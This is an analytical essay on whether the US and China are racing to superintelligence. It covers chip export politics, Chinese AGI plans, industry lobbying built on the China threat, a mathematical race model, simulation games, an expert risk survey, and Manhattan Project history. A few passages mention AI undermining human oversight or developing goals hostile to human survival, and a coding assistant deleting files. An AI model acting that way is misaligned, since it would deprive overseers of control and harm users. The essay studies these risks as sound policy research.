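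Congress has mostly sided with Mast. In January his committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review and block licences for chip exports, although Sacks opposed it. Some of the resistance was about Trump rather than AI or China, as his supporters saw the bill as an attack on his authority (Axios, 2026, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*). By July the bill was moving towards inclusion in the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the proposed curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it, along with two other export bills. The act would ban the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

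Trump may be willing to let China have American chips once they are out of date. In mid-November he told Fox News in Shenzhen that he might let Nvidia sell those chips to China in two or three years, once newer processors had arrived. On 29 November he told reporters that China should not have them (Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026)), which seems to conflict with his earlier remark, but he may have meant only while the chips are still current. He seems content with a comfortable lead rather than the largest possible one, which Sullivan had wanted.

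Trump has changed his tone more on the danger of AI itself. On 14 September he called fears that it would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he reached an accord with the heads of the big AI companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

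In these statements, Trump gives no sign that he plans to use the American lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped a government would. If he still thinks the danger from AI is mostly a hoax, he has little reason to do so. But he could sincerely fear what China would do if it took the lead.

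## Is China racing too, and who says so?

American officials and lab leaders justify much of their haste by pointing to China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks China hasn't joined the race to superintelligence. If he is right, fear of China is a poor reason to hurry, even when it is sincere.

China can compete hard in AI without racing to superintelligence, since a country that only wanted better factories would also build data centres and train models. A government that was racing would probably do four things:

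- name AGI or superintelligence as a goal, with a deadline and somebody in charge
- gather its best chips in a few places, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips working together
- spend on the same scale as the American labs
- stop telling foreigners what its scientists had learned.

The United States would fail some of these tests too. The US government has no programme to build superintelligence, because American companies are the ones racing. So the aims of Chinese companies matter as well as those of Chinese officials.

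### What Beijing says it wants

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan alarmed Washington, though many governments want to lead an important industry. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the most comprehensive guide to current policy is the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, which doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI through existing industries, above all to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes the goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. He connects it with a shrinking population, youth unemployment of 19% and weak demand at home. Leaders with those problems may well want robots in factories this decade more than superintelligence at an uncertain date.

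The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and has a separate chapter on computing power. It also includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Yi-Ling Liu, who wrote the Transformer article, considers this wording cautious and notes that the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* replies that this reading was safe in 2017 but isn't now, because the new plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. ChinaTalk seems right about the vocabulary, but the word "explore" doesn't commit anyone to a date or a sum of money, whereas the adoption target has a number and a deadline.

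In the *People's Daily*, China's top economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Comparing it with the atomic bomb would imply a different strategy, because a country that had the only nuclear weapons could threaten everyone else. Being first with electricity gave no country that kind of power. The gains went to countries that wired their factories and homes, and a delay of a year or two hardly mattered. Officials who think AI is like electricity have little reason to race to superintelligence, but they may still see AI as a contest. Yin Hejun, the science minister, has called it the "new focus of global great power competition".

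Chinese officials talked more about superintelligence in autumn 2026. In September the government dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The same week, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay about dangers to the regime, including "cognitive warfare against China". When Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", the foreign ministry said that it respected the change and attached importance to it (CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026), a polite response that made no commitments.

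Then in mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for a slowdown. But it makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. An official who takes superintelligence seriously as a danger could also come to see it as a weapon. So far, though, the emphasis has been on control. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that summer that AI must always remain "under human control"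 (ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*).

### Chips and money

Liu considers centralised computing power necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI, and finds no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise it. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American think tank, thinks people who call China's approach merely practical misunderstand how the system works. It says the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to put breakthroughs to use at scale. It concludes that the party-state now sees general intelligence as "both attainable and necessary".

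Both could be right about the computing centres. Suppose the state builds 50 of them with 20,000 chips each. That makes a million chips, but if every centre serves the hospitals and factories of its own region, no lab could use more than 2% of them for one training run. A million chips at a single site, reserved for one lab, would be much stronger evidence of a race. Jamestown's conclusion about the party-state's beliefs also relies partly on a statement by Alibaba's chief executive, who speaks for a company rather than the state.

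On spending, Liu contrasts the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese lab Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. That comparison is out of date. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reported in October that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion and perhaps $15 billion. But American fundraising has grown too, and $12 billion is about a seventh of what Anthropic raised in its share sale the following month. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also cites the Bank of China's announcement that it would put 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion, into the whole AI industry over five years. That is about $28 billion a year, a fifth of what Meta alone planned to invest in 2026.

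But low spending is weak evidence about motives, because Chinese labs couldn't have matched OpenAI even if they had wanted to. American export controls keep the best chips from them. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that with fewer chips and less capital, it wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale.

Beijing's response when it could get chips is better evidence. In September 2025, Chinese regulators told the country's biggest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, because they wanted to help domestic chip makers. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably have taken every useful chip it could get. China's government seems to have cared more about ending its dependence on American suppliers, which would take many years. But the chip was not one of Nvidia's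 best, so China gave up less by refusing it than it would have by refusing an H200.

### What the Chinese labs want

Chinese companies talk much more like their American rivals. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), calls the feedback loop of AI self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warns that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li (2026), *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*). jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". "The Last AI Built by Humans", published in September 2026 by researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies,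 sets out a five-stage plan for self-improving AI (CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026)).

These statements are as hard to interpret as those of American labs. Zhipu has sold shares to the public, and the promise of AGI may please investors in Hong Kong as much as in New York. In July, *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) described the company as putting AGI ahead of quick profits. This would be costly if it meant giving up revenue, but investors in young AI companies often prefer ambition to profits.

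Chinese researchers also disagree with Silicon Valley, and with one another, about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that adding computing power to language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that China's top state-funded AI institutes were exploring this route alongside large models. Someone who only counted data centres might therefore miss a Chinese race to AGI. But robots have to learn in factories and streets, so progress on this route would probably be slower and easier to see than a sudden jump in software.

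jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are starting to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Wu is an exception, at least in what he says. If the impression is right, most of these companies want to build something very valuable and don't expect it to let anyone overpower the rest of the world.

VandeHei reports that Chinese firms make five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, and that most experts his outlet consults put China's best models about half a year behind America's. This is evidence of ability rather than intention, but it makes China's present intentions less reassuring, because if Beijing decided to race, it would start only about six months behind by that estimate.

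### Could the race be secret?

Chinese labs let anyone download and study many of their best models for free. That makes sense for a company that is behind and wants users, but it is a strange way to seek a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI development doesn't yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

China's approach may be changing. *The three main doctrines* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. In July 2026 Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Either step could also be a response to American restrictions or an attempt to protect trade secrets.

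Beijing could have secret plans. The Manhattan Project was secret too, but it left a trace. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin. Chinese AI researchers are still publishing, and have just released a plan for self-improving AI.

The lack of visible evidence counts against a secret programme only to the extent that a programme would be hard to hide. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 30% chance that one exists, and that it would escape notice one time in three. After finding nothing, the analyst should lower the chance to 12.5%. If a programme would escape notice nine times out of ten, the chance falls only to about 28%. A project on the scale of OpenAI's would need enough chips, electricity and construction that suppliers would notice it and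 satellite images would show it, but a small team inside a large company would not need that much.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China "is not presently racing towards AGI". They said that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and they saw no sign of major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. Public evidence still supports their view of the government, though less firmly than it did then, but it supports their view of the companies less well. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in self-improving AI. The article appeared in the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns, so talk of a race no longer comes only from Americans.

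### Who told Washington there was a race?

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the race narrative and an actual race as separate sources of risk. They worried about corner-cutting on safety and about conflict. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). He and Loke think the real race to AGI is between American companies.

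"When the Chips Are Down" (2026), which he wrote with Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the claim. Liu's article draws on that paper and on interviews with China specialists. It follows the claim through newspaper advertisements, testimony and policy submissions, and compares it with what each speaker wanted from the government.

| Year | Who | Claim about China | What they wanted |
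|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Altman, to American intelligence officials | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government money for OpenAI |
| 2018 | Zuckerberg, to the Senate | Its companies would overtake American ones that faced stricter rules | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission led by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | Its progress "should concern all Americans" | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls |
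| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | A California safety bill would let it take the lead | Defeat of the bill |
| 2025 | OpenAI, to the White House | Its "autocratic, authoritarian AI" must not prevail | Faster data centres, more government customers and looser copyright rules |

This history can't establish that the speakers were insincere, because nearly everyone who talks to a government wants something from it, and a person who really thought China was winning would naturally ask for help. The individual cases give better clues to their sincerity.

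Altman's pitch is the most damaging because he made a specific claim and no evidence for it has emerged. The New Yorker reported that one official later concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI was looking that year for far more money than donors were likely to give. Altman may have misunderstood the State Council's plan, which was ambitious, but he should have checked before asking for billions.

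California's bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to contact their legislators to oppose it, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The argument that the bill would hand China the lead was weak, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the tests would have had to be extremely slow or expensive to make that difference. Some opponents may have been more worried about the rules that might follow. But Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, even though Amodei fears China as much as anyone in the industry. So a person could believe in the danger from China and still accept the bill.

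OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal. The appeal to competition with China has some merit on copyright, because a Chinese lab that could train on any book would have an advantage over an American one that couldn't. But the same reasoning would justify scrapping any rule that Chinese companies don't follow. In May 2023 Altman proposed to the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. But two years later he asked senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). At that hearing Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both talked about beating China, so he could expect senators to be receptive.

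AI companies and their investors also spend money on politics. In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has launched two super PACs. Before that, it funded the American Edge Project, whose advertisements warned of a race with China. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally.

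In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. That was about a fifth of what Leading the Future had raised. But the two sides disagree more about regulation than about China, since Public First Action also wants strict controls on chip exports to keep America ahead.

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race narrative a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage. Military contracts support this claim. While Palantir and Scale AI were calling for a bigger Pentagon budget to counter China, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won one worth $249 million. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which attributes competition between states to the pursuit of security rather than dominance, has three authors, including Schmidt and Alexandr Wang,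 who then ran Scale. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling him that America "Must Win the AI War".

### Sincere belief and convenient belief

A belief is convenient if its holder gains when other people accept it. Convenient beliefs can be sincere, and people easily believe what suits them. Private statements and choices that require sacrifice are again the best evidence of sincerity.

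Some of the private evidence suggests that the fear of China is real. Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans to his co-founders in 2017, when he wasn't lobbying the government. Axios reported in January 2025 that senior Biden officials were blunter in background conversations than in public, and that they had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". If they had talked up China only for effect, they would have been more relaxed about it in those conversations.

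Amodei has acted on his belief at some cost to Anthropic. He said in February 2026 that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. His support for export controls is more convenient, because they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors without reducing its sales. Nvidia, which does lose sales because of the controls, calls them "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each company argues that America will win through the policy that suits its own business.

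Zuckerberg's belief came at a convenient time. In 2016 he jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. In 2018, when the Senate was questioning him about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restrictions would help Chinese companies. He may have learned something about China in those two years, but he had also lost hope of doing business there and needed an argument against regulation.

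Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres. These investments are good evidence that he believes in the computing boom, but the fund would profit from that boom whether or not China was racing.

### The safety-minded promoters

People who worried about AI's dangers also helped to spread the narrative, and most of them had no product to sell. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would dominate permanently. These ideas implied that the United States should use its control of chips to stop China from getting AGI first. Liu cites a WIRED report that traces the October 2022 export controls to several people who had overlapped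 at CSET and the White House science office, including Buchanan and Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that concentrates on global catastrophic risks, is backed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It funded CSET and the RAND Corporation, two think tanks that advised on AI, and a programme that placed AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. It also once gave OpenAI $30 million, and it has close links with Anthropic. People in this network probably thought, as Aschenbrenner did, that a longer American lead would leave more time for safety. They seem to have been sincere, but they presented AGI as a prize that one country could keep, which gave other people a reason to hurry.

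The same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder. It also supports the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Hashim, a co-author of the paper, edits Transformer. Liu discloses the funding and names the foundation among those who shaped Biden's policy, which is some evidence that the funding didn't keep Liu from reporting on the foundation's role. A more serious weakness is that almost all the specialists Liu quotes agree with the article's argument. The article needed to answer objections like ChinaTalk's point about the Five-Year Plan.

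### The missile gap

Rendall and colleagues compare the AI lobby with earlier groups that had privileged information, gained from hawkish policies and exaggerated foreign threats. They cite the political scientist Jack Snyder, whose *Myths of Empire* (1991) explains how such groups get their way. A navy or an arms maker gains a great deal from a military build-up, while each taxpayer loses too little to organise against it. These groups also know more about the threat than anyone who might check their claims. If none of them can win alone, they support one another's projects, and the country ends up with a bigger programme than any of them wanted. They justify it by telling the public that the rival is dangerous and that delay would be fatal, and many leaders eventually come to believe this themselves.

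Trump's AI Action Plan resembles such a bargain. It offered labs fewer rules, data-centre builders faster permits, and contractors more military purchasing, and it presented all three as part of a race. Snyder's account fits chip exports less well, because Nvidia and Anthropic want opposite policies and have never reached a compromise.

The "missile gap" is the best-known case of an imaginary lead in an arms race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. The military services disagreed about it along the lines Snyder would have predicted. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave high estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, thought the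 Soviet Union had only a few. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had about four launchers and that the United States was far ahead.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", because he wanted to hide his weakness. Chinese executives who announce that superintelligence is their goal may also be exaggerating their strength, to impress investors or their government. American lobbyists can then quote them as proof of a race.

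Satellites are unlikely to settle whether China is racing, because AI is harder to count than missiles. China's labs are also much closer behind America's than Soviet missile forces were in 1961, so a Chinese threat could become real much sooner.

### How a false belief can start a real race

Suppose the American and Chinese governments would both rather not race, but each will start if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other is racing. China's leaders put the chance that America is racing at 40%, so they hold back. America's leaders would have put the chance that China is racing at 30%, but lobbyists persuade them that it is 70%, so they start. China's leaders see America's new data centres and export bans, raise their estimate to 90%, and start too. The lobbyists can now say they were right all along, although China started only after they had misled America's leaders,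 and no one needed to lie after that.

Parts of this sequence have already happened. The United States has restricted chip exports and said it wants dominance, while Chinese officials have pushed companies to use domestic chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tougher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. However, China would want its own chip industry even without a race, so not every step it takes to build one is a reaction to Washington.

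The narrative also weakens people in China who want to go more slowly. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the US AI Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening line about global dominance and said it made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. A Chinese official who proposes caution has to explain why the Americans aren't doing the same.

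Correcting the belief may not stop a build-up that has already begun. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no missile gap. The administration still went on to order 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, now visibly behind, put missiles in Cuba in 1962 and then began a huge build-up of its own, partly for other reasons. By about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

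## Would there be a race if everyone meant well?

Two governments that would both rather not race can still end up racing if each expects the other to. Some researchers argue more broadly that competition pushes labs and states into dangers none of them would choose alone, whatever their leaders' intentions.

Competition works against caution in two ways, neither of which requires anyone to want power. First, when a lab spends six months on extra tests, it alone loses time and customers, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from the safer model. Second, if five labs mean equally well but one is slightly more willing to release an untested model, that lab may win the customers, hire the researchers and train the next model first.

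### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this idea into a small mathematical model, which works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI. Chance sets it somewhere between zero and a maximum.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the others build nothing.
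4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

The e in the last step is enmity, or how much worse a team thinks a rival's safe victory would be than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster.

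Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − D. The overtaker's AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, which is also what the team can expect to gain. By letting the leader win, it would expect (1 − e)s. So it will cut its precautions and overtake if

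s − D > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can see this coming, so it can afford a safety level of only D/e, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues get the same result for any number of teams, with D as the gap between the best two. With a lead of 0.2, it gives these figures:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
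| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the trailing team would have to drop to a safety level of 0.3 to overtake, which is worth 0.3 to it. If it concedes, it gets 60% of 0.5, which is also 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

The more capable team wins in all three rows, and enmity affects only how much danger that team accepts to win. A longer lead would also make the team safer. In the model, the narrow gaps between the leading American labs would mean a small D and few precautions. But these figures are not forecasts, because nobody can measure capability and caution on the same scale.

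### The cost of knowing where you stand

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know everyone's capabilities, only their own, or nobody's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster if the widest possible gap in capability matters as much as the gap between full precautions and none:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
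|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams have no idea where they stand. A small cut in safety only slightly improves such a team's chance of winning, but a team that knows it is just behind can be sure that a small cut will put it in front, and the leader has to respond. At the lower level of enmity, though, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only their own strength. The paper explains this later, so its abstract's claim that the danger increases the more teams know is too simple.

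Real labs are probably closest to the bottom row, because they publish their models' scores on the same tests. But each can keep its newest work secret for a while. More competitors increase the risk in every row of the table. In the model, they reduce it only when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own strength.

### Enmity and good intentions

In the model, a team's reasons for wanting to win matter only if they affect its enmity. Someone who wants to rule has high enmity, because a rival's safe victory would make him a subject. An idealist who thinks that a rival would set up a permanent dictatorship also has high enmity. Two labs run by such idealists would skip as many safety precautions as two labs run by would-be rulers, so good intentions don't by themselves slow the race.

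Good intentions may even make a race more dangerous than greed does. A businesswoman might love to own the winning lab but expect to enjoy the cures whoever builds the AI. If she values her own victory at 100, a rival's at 70 and a disaster at 0, her enmity is 0.3. An idealist who dreads the rival's victory might value it at 10, for an enmity of 0.9. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of about 0.67 in a race between two such businesswomen, but only about 0.22 in a race between two such idealists.

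Even if OpenAI's founders were wrong to fear a dictatorship under Hassabis, the enmity that came from this fear has the same effect in the model as if they had been right.

Character still makes some difference. Anyone who cares about everyone's survival should consider a disaster far worse than a win by most rivals, and that lowers enmity. Idealists would reach an enmity of 0.9 only if they believed a rival's safe success would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe. Amodei might believe that about an autocracy with unchallengeable weapons, but he seems less likely to believe it about another American lab, even one he thinks is badly run.

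Fear that a rival will be careless is different from enmity, and in the model it gives a trailing lab no reason to race. If the leader has a safety level of 0.5 and a capability lead of 0.2, the trailing lab can overtake it only by dropping its own safety level below 0.3, which would make it more careless than the lab it feared. The builders' argument that the most careful lab should lead works in the model only for a lab that is also the most capable.

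### What the model leaves out

The race in the model lasts one round. Real labs compete for years, so they can build a reputation, retaliate against a rival that cuts corners, or learn from a small accident before a large one. The model also has only one winner, whereas several labs now sell AI systems of similar strength. If second place is still valuable, labs have less reason to take risks to come first.

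There is no regulator either, and a reader of *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, suggested adding one. According to another comment, developers will have to make an AI safe in at least some respects for it to be effective in the real world. To that extent, precautions would not slow a team down. This is plausible for everyday faults, such as a coding assistant that deletes files, because customers notice them, but less plausible for a rare fault that appears only once a system is very powerful.

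Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications, such as assuming that every team has the same enmity towards every other. They also left out enmity above 1, which would describe people who would rather see a disaster than a rival win. The model is more useful for identifying what increases the danger of a race than for estimating how dangerous the real one is.

### Playing the race

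Role-playing games let researchers observe how people respond to incentives, which modellers have to assume. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. On each turn, every team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort without seeing what the others have decided, and it can keep its choices secret afterwards. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, dice rolls partly determine whether it is safe.

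In at least 25 of the games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. In almost every game, at least one team advocated for AI safety. Yet no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in nearly every game.

The companies tended to lecture governments about safety while neglecting it themselves until late in the game. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Agreements to slow down or build the AI together were rare, and at least one team usually broke them secretly. The games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals. In some, the players paused before reaching AGI, which often prevented a catastrophe, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit this may be unrealistic.

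These results fit the structural view well, perhaps because the game's designers built some of that view into it. Three people helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote up what they remembered, with written reports for only 17 of the 43 games. The game rewards winning, and they call it implicitly zero-sum. Its players had nothing real to lose. A safety researcher playing a chief executive may deploy a dangerous system because she thinks a real chief executive would. So the games are better evidence of how informed people expect labs to behave than of what decent people would do if they ran one.

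The rules also gave regulation a limited role. In 2023 the designers added a set of policies based on research into governing frontier AI, but the analysis excludes games that used it. Players with better policies to choose from might have found it easier to stop.

### What experts fear from competition

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about.

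Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, tied for the most severe risk at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical, affordable precautions, the estimate fell to about 7%.

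The experts were less hopeful about the concentration of power. They put the chance of a catastrophe from it at 18%, and thought precautions would reduce that only to about 11%. This risk started higher than the risk from the race but fell less, even though, as Saeri and colleagues point out, a higher risk generally has more room to fall. They seem to think it easier to calm the race than to stop its winners from gathering power. One of them explained that the companies building AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which makes their advantage hard to reverse.

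The exact figures don't deserve much weight. Different experts rated different risks, and they may have imagined different precautions. Some nominated themselves for the study, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI's dangers may be unusually worried about them. The risks also overlap, since a race could cause a catastrophe through a cyberattack, which the study counts separately. One expert raised their score for competition after deciding that many of the worst outcomes could be traced back to it.

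The study doesn't test whether competition matters more than character, because nobody asked the experts to compare them. In the comments, one expert predicted that firms would release models even when their own staff thought serious harm was probable, and said car and chemical companies had done the same. The study is also not entirely independent of the games study, because Alexander Saeri helped write both.

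### The scientists who stayed

The Manhattan Project is a harder test of the structural view, because the rival that had inspired it dropped out of the race. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. Leona Woods Marshall, a physicist on the project, says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Reflecting on the Bomb* that "everyone was terrified" that the Germans were ahead. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist, recalled in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that the scientists thought they were losing the race with Hitler.

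They were wrong about that. In late 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project, according to The New York Review of Books. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, asked to leave when he learned of it, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to quit on moral grounds once a German bomb had been ruled out. The others kept working through Germany's surrender in May 1945 and tested a bomb in July.

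In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat later gave several reasons why scientists stayed on the atomic bomb project. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought that these scientists, who had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most of their colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work.

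The physicist Richard Feynman, who had also joined because of the German threat, later regretted not stopping to reconsider, according to Hodder Education Magazines' *Richard Feynman's legacy*. Someone who knew him recalled on Web of Stories that the scientists were so absorbed in the technical work that they hardly noticed that their original reason had gone.

In the model, a team with no rival left could take every precaution it liked, but the real project didn't slow down when its rival was gone. Fear of a competitor may explain why these scientists started, but it can't explain why they continued. Rotblat told an interviewer for the National Security Archive that the project's purpose had gradually changed from deterring Germany to ending the war quickly. For some leaders, the Soviet Union may also have replaced Germany as the rival. Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the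 project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union was then an American ally, and Rotblat was shocked.

The history also partly supports the view that institutions matter more than individuals. Security officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, so he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Anyone who might have followed his example didn't know of it at the time. Other scientists protested without leaving. In June 1945, a committee led by the physicist James Franck, with Seaborg as a member, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan, but the government didn't take the advice.

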